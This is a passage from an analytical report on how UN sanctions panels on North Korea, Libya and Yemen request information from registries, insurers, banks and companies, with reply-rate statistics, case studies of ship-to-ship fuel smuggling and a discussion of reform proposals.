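A panel asks a ship registry who owned a ship on a given date, whether a certificate is genuine, and when the ship joined or left the register. It asks owners and managers about charter contracts and cargo. The North Korea panel sent its requests to the flag state, the country under whose flag a ship sails. Some governments hire a private company to run their registry, as Liberia does with a company based in Virginia. Those governments have to pass the panel's questions on, and if no answer comes, the panel may not be able to tell whether the government or the company is responsible.

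The table gives the answers that the UN Panel of Experts received about five ships.

| Ship | Answer from the registry's country | Answer from the owner, charterer or manager | Paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Yuk Tung*, disguised as the *Maika* | Equatorial Guinea did not say whether the registration certificate was a forgery | A firm that had helped to set up the supposed owner could no longer reach its client | 9 |
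| *Shang Yuan Bao* | Panama said it had removed the ship from its register | The manager said the ship had supplied drinking water, not fuel | 16–17 |
| *New Regent* | Panama said it had started to remove the ship, and named the owner | The owner, operator and manager did not reply | 16–17 |
| *Xing Ming Yang 888* | Sierra Leone did not reply to several letters | A management company gave the same drinking-water explanation | 16–17 |
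| *Wan Heng 11* | Belize had removed the ship and told its owner | The owner sent the charter contract, but the charterer did not reply | 39–40 |

Panama's reply shows what a registry can do and the limits of what it knows. The panel wrote in August 2018, and Panama took action against both ships in early September and replied on 2 November. The timing suggests the letter prompted the removals, although the panel didn't claim this. For the *New Regent*, Panama named the registered owner as a company in the British Virgin Islands, which had not answered the panel either. Taking a ship off the register weakens the registry's control over it, and the owner can look for another flag. The panel recommended that flag states report every removal to it and to the committee, partly so that another registry wouldn't accept the ship by mistake.

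The panel asked Equatorial Guinea a simpler question. The *Yuk Tung* carried a certificate in its false name, and the panel wanted to know whether the document was forged or whether the registry had issued it based on false information. If the registry had issued it, there should have been an application with names on it. Equatorial Guinea had not replied by the time of the report, so the panel turned to the certificate, which named a Seychelles company as the ship's owner and gave a contact address at Vanguard Shipping Safety Management in Taiwan.

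In December 2018 Griffiths gave Vanguard 24 hours to identify the people behind the Seychelles company. Vanguard replied two days later that a "Mr. Lai" had hired it in May 2017 to help get a shipping identification number for that company. It supplied his telephone number but said it could no longer reach him. It also told the panel that it had never received an earlier letter, dated 19 December 2017. If that is true, its apparent year of silence was due to an undelivered letter.

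Zhejiang Wanheng Shipping, the Chinese owner of the tanker *Wan Heng 11*, had a strong reason to help the panel because it had lost its ship. It had let the tanker to a Hong Kong firm under a bareboat charter, in which the customer provides the crew and runs the ship. Belize removed the tanker from its register on 19 February 2018 and notified the owner that the ship had broken sanctions. The owner tried to get the tanker back, but the ship ended up under the North Korean flag.

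Zhejiang Wanheng gave the panel the charter contract and evidence of its attempts to contact Chen Chun-han, who represented the charterer. Its registered letters had come back undelivered. Chen did not answer the panel, and the Hong Kong company was dissolved in August 2018. A registry's notice had alerted the owner, and the owner's contract identified the charterer, but the inquiry then stalled.

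The *Shang Yuan Bao*'s manager, Jui Zong Shipping Management, was less helpful. It called the first of two suspected fuel transfers "a big misunderstanding" and said that its ship had pumped drinking water through the hoses. About the second, it sent none of the documents the panel requested and said that Taiwan's Ministry of Justice Investigation Bureau was looking into the case. As with OCN, a national investigation became a reason to withhold documents from a panel. The drinking-water explanation would have been a weak defence anyway. When a second management company used it, the panel pointed out that the Council had banned all transfers at sea with North Korean ships.

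### Insurers

The panel asked insurers about protection and indemnity cover, which pays for harm that a ship causes to others, such as damage from an oil spill. Ports often ask for proof of this cover, so a smuggler may need it too. In 2018 the panel wrote to the insurers of foreign-flagged ships that it had linked to illegal transfers to ask what they did to prevent their services from helping North Korea.

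None of the insurers that replied said that they monitored AIS signals from the ships concerned (paragraph 43). An insurer could confirm that a policy existed and who had bought it, but it probably couldn't say whether the ship had stopped transmitting for two days in the East China Sea. A leading British insurer covered one of the ships in the *Yuk Tung* case, and the false papers and signals triggered no alert. Even a full answer from such an insurer might have given the panel little more than what the customer had told the insurer. Griffiths (2019), in *Written Statement*, told a US House of Representatives subcommittee that the checks made by most traders, banks and insurers "fall extremely short".

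The panel's account of this survey does not name any insurer that refused to answer or give the number of replies. On this evidence, the main problem was that insurers had never collected the information, which a duty to answer letters would not have changed. The panel suggested that governments require insurers to check ship-tracking (AIS) records and to include a clause on switching off AIS in contracts for higher-risk ships.

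In a separate survey, the panel found that most classification societies, which inspect ships and certify their condition, had already withdrawn their services from ships involved in the illegal trade. But they generally didn't give the reason when they informed flag states and owners, so another society could take on the same ship without knowing about the breach (paragraph 46). The panel asked the societies to tell the sanctions committee when they dropped a ship for breaking sanctions.

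Insurance can also be used to store money. Kim Chol Yong, a North Korean diplomat posted to an EU country, had arranged a shipment of generators that the Netherlands intercepted in 2016. More than a year later, Kim and his wife cashed in life insurance savings worth over a million euros (paragraph 121). The panel recommended that governments make clear to national agencies that insurers count as financial institutions and must freeze assets under the sanctions.

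### Banks

A panel wants to know who controls an account, who paid into it and where the money went. In the main North Korean cases, the panel put these questions to governments, because bank secrecy makes it difficult for banks to answer directly. The answers depended on what each government was willing to look for and pass on.

Zambia did a lot to help the panel investigate Malaysia-Korea Partners (MKP), a business group that the panel had linked to North Korea's intelligence agency, the Reconnaissance General Bureau. MKP in Malaysia had told the panel that its Zambian operations were independent. Zambia opened its own investigation and sent documents showing that MKP's North Korean founder had visited at least twice in 2017, which cast further doubt on that claim.

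The panel also analysed the Zambian accounts of a related construction company. It found regular cash and cheque activity, with cheque deposits followed by incoming transfers and then withdrawals (paragraphs 128 to 131). It had seen the same pattern in the accounts of other North Korean networks. A builder that pays its workers in cash might have similar statements, so the pattern doesn't prove a breach. Having the account records meant the panel could make the comparison itself rather than rely on the company's description.

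China's answer about an account in Shanghai was much narrower. Another Member State had closed accounts belonging to two agents of the Reconnaissance General Bureau, and some of the money had gone to an account at a Shanghai bank in the name of one agent's wife. When the panel asked about this account, China replied that it had "not found any account opened by the [RGB]" in Chinese financial institutions (paragraph 126). The reply did not address the wife's account, and although it may well be true, an intelligence agency is unlikely to open an account in its own name. The panel couldn't follow the money any further. The first country might have prevented this by freezing the agents' accounts, as the sanctions required, instead of closing them and letting the money leave.

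When the panel asked South Africa about accounts that North Korean diplomats might hold there, South Africa said it would check with its Financial Intelligence Centre, the agency that collects reports of suspicious payments (paragraph 83). The panel was still waiting for the result when it finished its report.

When a payment crosses borders, a panel may have several banks to ask. In earlier reports, the panel traced payments by Glocom, which sold military radios for North Korea. Companies registered in Hong Kong started the transfers, and several correspondent banks in New York cleared them. If the bank in Hong Kong doesn't answer, the bank in New York may still have the payment message, and the recipient's bank has another copy. At least eight Hong Kong front companies paid into OCN's account in Singapore, so that account's records would identify them even if none replied. The panel would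 then have to find out who was behind each company.

The UN Panel of Experts on Libya's *Final report of the Panel of Experts established pursuant to resolution 1973* (2024) found ten Member States and 16 financial institutions in "repeated non-compliance with the asset freeze". These were breaches of the rules on frozen Libyan assets, so the figure of 16 is not a count of banks that ignored the panel's letters. The problems included inconsistent charges for negative interest and management fees, active management of the frozen investments, and inconsistent treatment of the income those investments earned. Some of the breaches had reduced the value of the assets.

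In the Libyan case, the state fund that owned much of the money, the Libyan Investment Authority, also had a reason to talk to the panel. It wanted to reinvest its frozen assets and argued that the freeze was depleting them. It could therefore be a second source on what the banks had done, whereas a smuggler's front company would be unlikely to volunteer its statements. But an owner's figures also need checking. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya found that the fund's assets had in fact grown since the freeze began and that the data in its investment plan were inconsistent.

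### Whose silence does the most damage?

The damage from a missing reply depends mainly on whether anyone else has the information. An insurer's silence probably does the least damage, because the insurers that did reply knew little about the ships' movements. A registry's records matter more, but a panel can sometimes find copies elsewhere. Indonesia, for example, found registration papers from both Sierra Leone and North Korea on board the *Wise Honest* when it inspected the ship.

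A manufacturer is much harder to replace as a source when the goods have serial numbers. If the lathe's maker refused to say who bought it, the panel might never find the distributor. But the car makers at least replied, and a maker with a reputation to protect has some reason to. Makers are less useful for tracing oil, coal and vodka, because one barrel or bottle looks much like another.

The North Korea panel's inquiries most often stalled with brokers, forwarders and small trading companies in the middle of the chain. Golden Luxury, Danxing and Setyatmoko may have been the only ones who knew both the supplier and the next buyer. A legal duty to answer might have worked on an established forwarder such as Müller + Partner, which had an office and a business to lose, but it would have had much less effect on a company like the *Wan Heng 11*'s charterer, which could dissolve.

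A panel's investigation probably suffers most when a bank doesn't answer. A front company can ignore a letter or disappear, but it usually needs a bank account to pay for a cargo, and the bank will still exist when the panel writes to it. Banks in Singapore and the United States had handled payments for the *Yuk Tung*'s fuel, so their records might have shown who was paying even though Golden Luxury didn't answer. The name on the account could belong to another front company, but the panel would at least have a new lead. If a deal is done in cash or by barter, there may be no bank to ask.

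This judgement rests on a few cases, most of them from one panel in one year. The cases also suggest that the bank itself often doesn't decide whether to answer. The panel got account information from Zambia and a denial from China because those governments chose to respond that way, and its report doesn't show whether the bank in Shanghai would have answered differently.

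## How often are the requests answered?

Judging by the panels' published counts, fewer than half of their letters get a reply in time. In the two recent reports that give separate figures, companies answered more often than governments did. In the Libya report, which has the larger sample, much of that difference comes from one banking group and six aviation firms.

### The panels' own counts

Some panels publish tables of the letters they sent and the replies they received. The table below combines figures from the UN Panel of Experts on Libya for 2023 and 2024 with figures from the UN Panel of Experts on Yemen for 2025. The last row comes from a 2021 report by the North Korea panel, which counted governments and companies together.

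| Panel and period | Recipients | Letters sent | Answered | Share answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libya, July to November 2023 | Governments | 22 | 11 | 50% |
| Libya, July to November 2023 | Companies (both law firms) | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| Libya, November 2023 to October 2024 | Governments | 126 | 50 | 40% |
| Libya, November 2023 to October 2024 | Companies | 43 | 24 | 56% |
| Libya, November 2023 to October 2024 | Two European bodies and a Libyan armed force | 8 | 7 | 88% |
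| Yemen, to August 2025 | Governments | 77 | 29 | 38% |
| Yemen, to August 2025 | Companies | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| Yemen, to August 2025 | Houthi foreign ministry | 6 | 0 | 0% |
| Yemen, to August 2025 | UN humanitarian office | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| North Korea, 2021 | All recipients together | Not given | Not given | Under 50% |

Governments answered 90 of the 225 letters (40%) across the three sets of figures. The rate was higher in the first Libya period than in the second, but 22 letters over four months are too few to show a trend.

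The Yemen panel left the unanswered-letter cells blank for its three companies. All three must have replied, because the panel's total of 55 unanswered letters consists of 48 to governments, six to the Houthis (the armed movement that controls much of northern Yemen) and one to the UN's own humanitarian office. The Libya figures for governments contain a small error, since 50 answered letters and 75 outstanding ones make 125, not 126. Malta's row lists two letters and one reply but nothing outstanding.

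### Which governments answer?

Response rates vary widely between governments, and a few governments receive a large share of the letters. In the main Libya period, Libya answered 11 of the panel's 25 letters and Türkiye answered five of 15. Those two countries received almost a third of all the letters to governments. Italy answered one of six, Spain one of five, and Jordan none of four. In the Yemen count, Djibouti answered none of its five letters, while Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates each answered one of five.

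Among the five permanent members of the Security Council, Russia answered all seven letters it received from the two panels, and the United Kingdom answered all four. China answered one of three, the United States two of eleven, and France none of five. Russia has vetoed the renewal of panels and the United States has defended them, so a government's response rate is a poor guide to its support for the panels' work. A reply may also not be useful, as Russia's answer about the *Patriot*'s fuel transfers showed.

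The subject of a letter may matter more than who receives it. The Libya panel's list of those it consulted includes commercial banks in Bahrain, Belgium, Luxembourg and the United Kingdom, which it presumably asked about frozen Libyan assets. The governments of those four countries answered all twelve letters they received. The other 41 governments answered 38 out of 114, or 33%. The panel didn't publish the subject of each letter, so the link between subject and response is only an inference. But a finance ministry that already supervises an asset freeze probably has the figures to hand, whereas a question about how armoured vehicles reached a Libyan militia is harder to answer and more embarrassing.

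Some governments also have something to hide. In its next report, the Libya panel found five Member States in breach of the arms embargo (Lester, 2026, *UN Panel of Experts presents annual Libya sanctions report*). Three of them, Egypt, Italy and Türkiye, had answered 7 of the 23 letters the panel sent them in the previous period, or 30%. That is somewhat below the average for governments, but the panel may have written to them so often because it suspected them.

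### Which companies answer?

The Libya panel named all 36 companies it wrote to in the main period, but it did not sort them by trade. The grouping below relies on the companies' names and what is generally known about their business, and a few could reasonably go in another row.

| Trade | Companies | Letters sent | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation (operators, a hangar company and a flight-tracking service) | 6 | 9 | 9 |
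| Banking | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Law firms | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Other defence goods and services | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Vehicle makers | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Boat and ship builders | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Shipping and marine services | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| Importers and traders | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Electricity supplier, and one company of unclear trade | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The two banks, "Arab Banking Corporation B.S.C." and "Bank ABC", appear to be one group under two names. The Central Bank of Libya is the majority owner, so the group has closer ties to the subject of the sanctions than most banks would. Its perfect reply record is encouraging but covers only one group. The panel also consulted Euroclear, HSBC and other banks, some by video call. None of those appear in the table of letters, so the reply rate leaves out much of what the panel learned from the financial sector.

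All six aviation firms answered every letter. One of them, Flightradar24, publishes the positions of aircraft, and the panel may have wanted its data rather than an account of its conduct. The others include private jet and helicopter operators and an air ambulance company. Regulators require banks and aircraft operators to hold licences and keep detailed records, and those records might make a panel's questions less work to answer. An operator might also worry that ignoring the UN would put its licence at risk. But the letters are not public, and the panel may simply have asked these firms easier questions.

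Makers of vehicles and boats replied much less often, answering three of ten letters. The replies came from the American company AM General, which makes the Humvee, one other vehicle maker and one boat builder. Damen, a large Dutch shipbuilder, had not replied by the cut-off. Manufacturers look less responsive here than in the North Korea case, where Rolls-Royce and Toyota both replied. A car maker whose product turns up in Pyongyang can present itself as a victim of smuggling, but a maker of armoured vehicles or patrol boats may have sold them directly to Libya's region, so its lawyers would probably be more nervous about the letter.

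Shipping companies and traders answered two letters out of ten. This fits the North Korean cases, where inquiries usually stalled among the firms in the middle of the chain. Here too, the companies that did not reply included some that are not obscure, such as Solstad Offshore, a Norwegian shipowner, and BBC Chartering, a German heavy-cargo carrier. A missing reply is not evidence that either did anything wrong.

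The state-owned General Electric Company of Libya, the country's electricity supplier, did not answer either. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya identified it as the main source of the surplus diesel that armed groups were smuggling abroad. Libya's own Audit Bureau had the legal power to see the company's books, but armed men guarding the headquarters turned its auditors away, and it was unable to audit the company in 2022 or 2023.

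The list of 36 includes no ship registries or insurers, so these figures don't show how often either replies. Any questions the panel sent to flag states would count as letters to governments.

### How solid is the companies' lead?

In the main Libya period, companies answered 56% of the letters sent to them and governments answered 40%. Seven fewer replies from companies would have removed the gap. If both groups were equally likely to answer, a difference at least this large would still occur about one time in fifteen, according to a standard statistical test. That test overstates the evidence for a difference here because it treats every letter as independent, while a company that answers one letter will probably answer the next.

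Repeat letters explain most of the gap between companies and governments, because the two groups answered at similar rates when the panel wrote only once. Of the companies, 30 received a single letter and 12 of those answered (40%). Of the governments, 25 received a single letter and nine answered (36%).

The difference between companies and governments is among those that received more than one letter from the panel. Six companies, counted by name, answered 12 of 13 letters, while 20 governments answered 41 of 101. A likely reason is that the panel writes to a company again when its first answer was useful and raised another question. The panel has to keep writing to Libya and Türkiye whether or not they answer, because so many of its cases involve them.

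Leaving out the best respondents among both companies and governments gives a similar result. Companies other than the banking group and the aviation firms answered 10 of 29 letters, or 34%. The rate for governments falls from 40% to 33% without the four that answered all twelve of their letters.

The panel's company table also gives conflicting dates. Its heading gives the period as 16 November 2023 to 12 May 2024, but the footnote to that heading gives the end date as 31 October 2024, the same as in the table for governments. If the heading is right and the panel sent its last company letter by 12 May, every company had more than five months to reply before the October cut-off, while some governments may have had only a few weeks. This could account for part of the companies' lead. The heading may be left over from an earlier draft, since the table for European bodies and the Libyan armed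 force has the same mismatch, but the report doesn't make clear which date is right.

The Yemen figures add little because they cover only three companies. All three replied, but if one had not, the response rate would have dropped to 67%.

### What the counts leave out

Reply rates count every reply, whatever it contains. The Libyan Arab armed forces, which control the east of the country, answered all six letters from the UN Panel of Experts on Libya, one of the highest reply rates among those the panel wrote to. In February 2024 they also sent an eight-volume, 556-page response to the panel's previous report. The panel nevertheless concluded that the armed forces were using their control of the sea routes from Benghazi's old harbour to smuggle large quantities of fuel.

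The panel knows that answers can be poor. Its list of warning signs for suspicious flights includes air operators that give "limited, inaccurate or no information" when asked. The table would show only those that give no information as not having replied. Noble House's reply about the vodka would also count as an answer, although it came without the records the North Korea panel wanted. A count of questions answered would be more informative than a count of letters, but neither panel published one.

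A low reply rate can also understate cooperation, because a government that leaves letters unanswered may be helping in other ways. Yemen's government had not answered 10 of the 15 letters sent to it by August 2025, but it had let the experts inspect seized goods in July. Libya left 14 of 25 letters unanswered, but the Libya panel reported better cooperation from the country's foreign ministry and met 24 Libyan government bodies in 2024, some of them for the first time in four years. Much of the substantive exchange may take place in face-to-face meetings, which the reply rate does not count.

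Readers also cannot identify late answers, although the Libya panel allowed a week's grace after its last deadline of 24 October 2024. Neither panel gave dates for individual letters, so readers cannot tell how long a typical reply took.

The UN Panel of Experts on Libya describes one slow exchange in *التقرير النهائي لفريق الخبراء المنشأ عملا بالقرار 1973 (2011)* (2026), the Arabic edition of its next final report. The panel asked the Libyan authorities for visas on 4 April 2025, heard nothing, asked again on 22 August and received the visas on 7 October. For six months the request would have looked like a refusal. In November the experts visited Tripoli and Benghazi and met with 24 Libyan bodies. The 2024 count of letters to governments left out visa requests, so it would not have shown the delay or the useful result.

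The counts probably also mix information requests with letters offering an opportunity to reply. A company that the panel is about to accuse has more reason both to answer and to be careful about what it sends.

Law firms further complicate the company figures, because when a shipowner's lawyers answer for it, the reply is counted as the law firm's. Law firms received four letters in the main Libya period and answered three, presumably on behalf of clients. In the few months before, the panel had written to two law firms and heard from neither, although one of them, Squire Patton Boggs, answered a letter in the next period.

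Most importantly, a panel chooses its recipients, and it writes only to companies it can identify and find an address for, which excludes many front companies. When it asks a government about a company instead, the table records only whether the government answered. The three companies that replied to the Yemen panel are a very small group and may be unusual.

### Are companies the weak link?

In these figures, companies are better than governments at answering panels on the simplest count, and about as good on the more careful comparisons. The UN Panel of Experts on Yemen blamed governments, listing among its main difficulties a "lack of timely information-sharing among Member States and with the Panel".

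The response rates do not justify bypassing governments and writing to companies instead. The companies that the panels wrote to directly may have been the ones most likely to answer. A government can also obtain records that a bank could not lawfully send to a panel. In the main Libya period, 19 of the 43 company letters were still unanswered at the cut-off, leaving many invoices and contracts missing.

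An investigation like the one into the smuggled lathe is also less likely to succeed than the average reply rate suggests, because the panel would need answers to four rounds of letters, one after another. If each round has a 56% chance of an answer, the rate for companies in Libya, and the answers are independent, the chance of getting all four is about 10%. At the governments' rate of 40%, it is between 2% and 3%. Both figures assume that every reply contains the name the panel needs.

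To have an even chance of reaching the end of the chain, the panel would need each company to answer about 84% of the time. In the Libya table, only banking and aviation did better than that. The manufacturers, traders and shipping firms, which most resemble the companies in the lathe's chain, answered far less often.

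## What can a panel do when nobody answers?

A panel can publish that a company didn't answer, treat the silence as a warning sign, report it to the sanctions committee, or recommend adding the company to the sanctions list. These steps may worry a company that could lose its bank or its reputation, but a shell company can usually ignore them. Panels therefore rely heavily on other evidence, which often shows that a cargo moved but not who paid for it.

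### Why would a company answer?

A company with a bank, an insurer or customers in a country that enforces sanctions has good reason to care what a panel writes. Banks there check customers against commercial databases of risky people and companies. Participants in a 2014 review of UN sanctions, sponsored by five governments, warned that a mention in a panel's report could put a company in one of these databases (United Nations, 2015). Companies on the sanctions list could petition for removal, but those only named in a report had no recourse. A company therefore has its best chance to defend itself before the report is published.

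The oil trader Hin Leong benefited from opening its records on the fuel that reached the disguised tanker *Yuk Tung*. The UN Panel of Experts then wrote that the company had shown itself to be an "unwitting party", a statement Hin Leong could show to its banks.

Suppose a company's bank account is worth $10 million a year to it, and answering a panel would cost $50,000 in legal fees. If its files contain nothing incriminating, the company gains by answering as long as that lowers its chance of losing the account by more than half a percentage point. A shell company that can open another account under another name has almost nothing to protect, so it doesn't gain by answering even if the legal fees are low.

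The threat of being named in a panel's report may be weaker than companies fear. According to *How Countries Continue to Underestimate Their Risk Exposure to North Korea*, a commentary from the London security think tank RUSI, database firms often include only names that the UN has listed or a panel has recommended for listing, and leave out thousands of others that appear in the reports.

A shell company may no longer exist by the time a panel writes to it. Marine Chain, a Hong Kong company that planned an online market for ships, registered in April 2018 and closed that September. In October a Member State told the North Korea panel that at least one North Korean was behind the company. Marine Chain's chief executive replied to the panel, but he gave contradictory information and said he had lost contact with the owner.

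### Publicising the silence

The Libya panel's published table of letters shows which companies had not answered by the cut-off, including Damen, Solstad Offshore and BBC Chartering. If these three knew that their failure to answer might be published, that didn't persuade them to answer, though it may have persuaded others. The table is on page 75 of a 299-page document and omits what the panel asked. A customer of Solstad who found it couldn't tell whether the letter concerned a serious allegation or a routine check.

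Publicity probably works better when the panel's report links the silence to a particular case. The North Korea panel's 2021 report described its questions to governments about suspicious ships and companies. Lloyd's List's *UN calls for more robust monitoring of subterfuge shipping* highlighted the weak answers for shipping industry readers. China said it did "not have information to share at the current stage" about two cargo ships suspected of carrying North Korean coal, and the United Kingdom was still looking into a British-registered company. Lloyd's List expected the exposure to pressure governments to act.

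The 2014 review would have taken away much of this tool. It recommended that panels give suspects' names to the committee in confidence and keep them out of published reports, because publication could warn suspects about a national investigation or give them time to hide their money. That is a fair concern, but a company that knows its name will stay secret has less reason to answer.

### Reading something into silence

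The UN Panel of Experts on Libya treats a poor or missing answer from an aircraft operator as "indicative of covert or illicit activity". This is one of its fourteen warning signs for arms flights, which also include unloading in the dark, switching off the aircraft's tracking signal and the operator having no website. The panel requires several signs before it reports a breach, but doesn't specify how many.

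A company's silence is weaker evidence of guilt when innocent companies often stay silent too. Suppose a panel writes to 100 companies, 20 of which took part in smuggling, and 16 of those 20 ignore the letter. Suppose 40% of the innocent companies also ignore it, which is close to the share of company letters that went unanswered in the main Libya count. That adds 32 innocent companies to the 16 guilty ones, so only a third of the silent companies would be guilty, compared with a fifth of all 100.

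If only 5% of the innocent companies stayed silent, only four innocent companies would be silent, and 80% of the silent companies would be guilty. Aviation may be closer to this second case, because all six aviation firms in the Libya count answered every letter. The panel's rule therefore seems reasonable for aircraft operators, although six firms are a small sample. It would be much less fair to vehicle makers or shipping companies, which often don't reply.

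Two of these signs can also share an innocent cause. A small operator with no website may never have received the letter because the panel had no good address for it. The panel would then count both the missing website and the silence as warning signs.

### Going to the committee

The UN Panels of Experts on Yemen and Libya each have a rule about telling their sanctions committee when someone fails to supply information. The Yemen panel considers whether the failure is serious enough to count as non-compliance with a Council resolution, while the Libya panel "may consider" reporting it. Both rules come from the panels' methods for investigating human rights abuses and violations of the laws of war, so it is unclear whether either panel would use its rule against a bank or a freight forwarder. Either committee would also struggle to find a breach, because the Council has mostly urged cooperation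 rather than required it.

Reporting a silent company to a sanctions committee may achieve nothing. The committee decides by consensus, so any of its fifteen members can block a decision. *Achievements, challenges and opportunities resulting from the recommendations of the Compendium* (2017), a United Nations follow-up to the 2014 review, recorded a proposal by New Zealand to reconsider this practice. In the 2014 review, experts said that some committees gave them little support when a government disputed their findings.

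Some recipients also have little left to lose by ignoring a panel. The Houthis answered none of the Yemen panel's letters, and their leader was already on the sanctions list.

A panel's strongest threat is to recommend a listing, which can lead to an asset freeze or, for a ship, a ban from ports. Ignoring a letter is not normally a ground for listing, so the panel also needs evidence of a breach. On the Yemen and Libya panels, all the experts must agree to recommend a listing, whereas a majority can approve the rest of a report, so one doubtful expert can stop a recommendation before any government sees it.

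In October 2023 RUSI found that the UN had put fewer than 5% of the people, companies and ships mentioned in the North Korea panel's reports on its sanctions list. RUSI used a database it had built with the news outlet NK News from reports published between 2010 and 2023. The reports also name witnesses, victims of fraud and companies that did nothing wrong, so the figure doesn't show what share of the panel's recommendations the committee rejected.

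According to the same commentary, the Council had added nobody to the North Korea list since 2018, despite numerous recommendations. RUSI blamed political disagreement, often from Russia and China, and said that the evidence was frequently detailed. The committee had once been much quicker, listing 27 ships and 21 companies and other bodies on 30 March 2018. One of the ships was the *Yuk Tung*, which took on fuel under a false name seven months later.

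A panel's recommendation to list a company can hurt the company even if the committee does nothing, because database firms include companies recommended for listing in their databases. A bank might close the company's account on that basis. This gives panels some leverage over established companies, but it also means a company can suffer much of the harm of a listing without any decision by the committee.

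### Evidence from elsewhere

Governments supply much of the evidence that companies don't. The North Korea panel received satellite and aerial images of ships transferring fuel at sea, which it could not have collected itself. However, governments choose what to share and may have a stake in the result. One government told the panel that the Russian tanker *Patriot* had supplied North Korean ships in January 2018, but gave it no images of the transfers. The ship's owner and its affiliate didn't answer the panel's questions, so the panel had little evidence beyond that government's claim.

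The dispute over North Korea's oil imports shows what even good intelligence can miss. The United States counted at least 148 tanker deliveries between January and 18 August 2018. An average of about 3,400 barrels per delivery would have reached the annual cap of 500,000 barrels. But an image of a tanker in port doesn't show how full it is, so the United States estimated the volumes under three scenarios. Russia called the information "fragmentary" and asked for a full investigation. The panel concluded that it lacked definitive evidence that North Korea had exceeded the cap. Records of how much fuel each tanker had loaded could have settled much of the argument.

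Experts sometimes also ask their own governments for practical help. In a Columbia University study, *Improving Implementation of UN Security Council Sanctions Resolutions*, Brewer and Nephew (2017) found that panel members often did this because they had no other source of support. Relying on their governments made the panels seem less independent. Brewer had spent five years on the UN's earlier Iran panel.

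Commercial data is less political, and the UN can buy it. The Yemen panel uses satellite images from private companies, shipping and aviation databases, and mobile phone records. But smugglers can feed false information into the same systems. From May 2018 the *Yuk Tung* broadcast the identity number of another tanker, the *Hika*, which was anchored off West Africa, more than 7,000 miles away, and the commercial tracking platforms raised no alert.

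Once a Member State had reported the *Yuk Tung*'s fuel transfer, the panel could use tracking data and scrapyard records to show that the ship was posing as the *Hika*. The real *Hika* had reached a shipbreaking beach in Bangladesh on 9 October, nineteen days before the transfer. Databases are therefore good for testing a lead, but they don't contain the contract or the payment record.

When a company doesn't answer, a panel can sometimes use leaked documents instead. The General Electric Company of Libya didn't answer the Libya panel, but a Libyan official confidentially gave the experts the 2022 letter appointing its chairman. The panel published the letter as part of its case that armed groups had gained control over the company. It had to protect its source, so readers can't judge why the official passed on that document or what else was in the file. A panel also can't plan for leaks,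 and a forged document could lead it to accuse the wrong company.

Private investigators can spend longer on a case than a panel with a one-year mandate. C4ADS, a non-profit research group in Washington, took evidence of ships with false identities directly to the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping. The agency's legal committee saw the evidence, but Lloyd's List reported that a Member State would have to take up the matter before the committee could consider formal action. An investigator's funders may also influence which cases it pursues. If the investigator and the panel bought the same tracking data, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

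After Russia ended the North Korea panel, eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team in October 2024. No single government can end it with a veto, and it can draw on its members' intelligence. But its members all support the sanctions and include neither Russia nor China, so those two governments can dismiss its findings more easily than a UN panel's.

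### Proposals for reform

Reformers over the past decade mostly tried to make cooperation easier while leaving it voluntary. Australia, Finland, Germany, Greece and Sweden sponsored the 2014 review, which produced 150 recommendations. For companies, it proposed a contact point in the UN Secretariat, practical guidance on sanctions and regular meetings. It also proposed that the Council encourage national laws that would help carry out sanctions, but this proposal did not include a duty for companies to answer panels.

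Its main institutional idea was a technical committee that would give governments consistent guidance on all UN sanctions. A draft resolution proposed the committee in 2014, but the Council didn't adopt the draft. By 2017 one permanent member had objected to the whole review, arguing that a Council working group had covered the relevant issues in 2006. Some governments also thought contact with companies was a job for national authorities, not the UN.

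The review did lead to smaller changes. More committees began to report in public, and SWIFT, the network that banks use to send payment messages, gave its members immediate access to updates of the UN sanctions lists. The updates helped banks block listed customers but gave panels no new information about payments.

Brewer and Nephew asked fifteen committee members, UN officials and panel experts what they needed. They made six proposals, including training, a guidebook for governments and a way to match panels with outside donors and laboratories. They also suggested a fund for extra needs such as specialised databases. These measures would help a panel work around missing replies, but would not oblige anyone to answer. Money was still short in 2024, when the Libya panel had to delay a visit to Benghazi, partly because of its travel budget, and send fewer experts on its second trip to Tripoli.

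The North Korea panel's 2019 recommendations appealed to companies' own interests. If registries, insurers and oil traders all penalised ships for switching off their tracking signals, a captain who did this could lose the ship's flag, its insurance and its next contract. None of the registries that had replied to the panel's survey was monitoring those signals. Two years later, the panel was still asking registries to employ staff to monitor their fleets and to publish lists of the ships they had removed. It also wanted classification societies to check ships for extra transmitters. The repetition suggests that its earlier advice had limited effect. The panel closed in 2024.

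In 2025 the Yemen panel recommended mechanisms for sharing information systematically and on time, both among national agencies and with the panel. These would address its complaint that governments answer late, but only if governments agreed to take part. When the Council renewed the sanctions that November, it still only urged governments and others to cooperate with the panel.

### The case for voluntary cooperation

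Voluntary cooperation can be fast. A Member State reported the *Yuk Tung*'s fuel transfer on 11 November 2018. By 10 December, Hin Leong had told the panel that it had withdrawn its ships from the East China Sea, and the panel's February report described both traders' cooperation. A company facing a legal demand might have spent those weeks challenging the demand's scope in court.

People may also volunteer things a panel would not know to ask for. One oil supplier and shipowner told the North Korea panel that brokers on WeChat had asked him at least twice to switch off his ship's tracking signal. The panel also learned that one ship had proved its identity before a transfer by sending a photograph of the last digits of a banknote. A legal demand for contracts and invoices would probably not have produced either detail.

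Trust matters most to sources who fear prosecution. The 2014 review heard concerns that panels could lose access to information if people saw them as part of criminal investigations. At meetings in 2024, the Libya panel explained its methods to authorities that had responded to its previous report. It noted better cooperation from the foreign ministry that year. The explanations may have helped, but the panel didn't claim that they caused the change.

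These examples show that voluntary cooperation can work, but not that companies would have been slower or less candid under a legal duty. Most of the helpful companies also had something to gain, such as a cleared name or the return of a ship. The panel's praise for Hin Leong's "full transparency" applied to only one deal. The company collapsed in 2020, after its founder admitted hiding from its banks about $800 million in losses.

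## How do binding information duties work where they exist?

Treaty duties to report information, like UN sanctions, usually apply to companies through national law. This is how the Chemical Weapons Convention and the nuclear safeguards system work. A national court can also order a company to hand over records. In 2019, a US court ordered three Chinese banks to do so in a case about North Korean payments. Routine declarations arrive much more reliably than answers to a sanctions panel's letters, but governments have still filed them late, left things out and lied.

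### What a chemical plant has to declare

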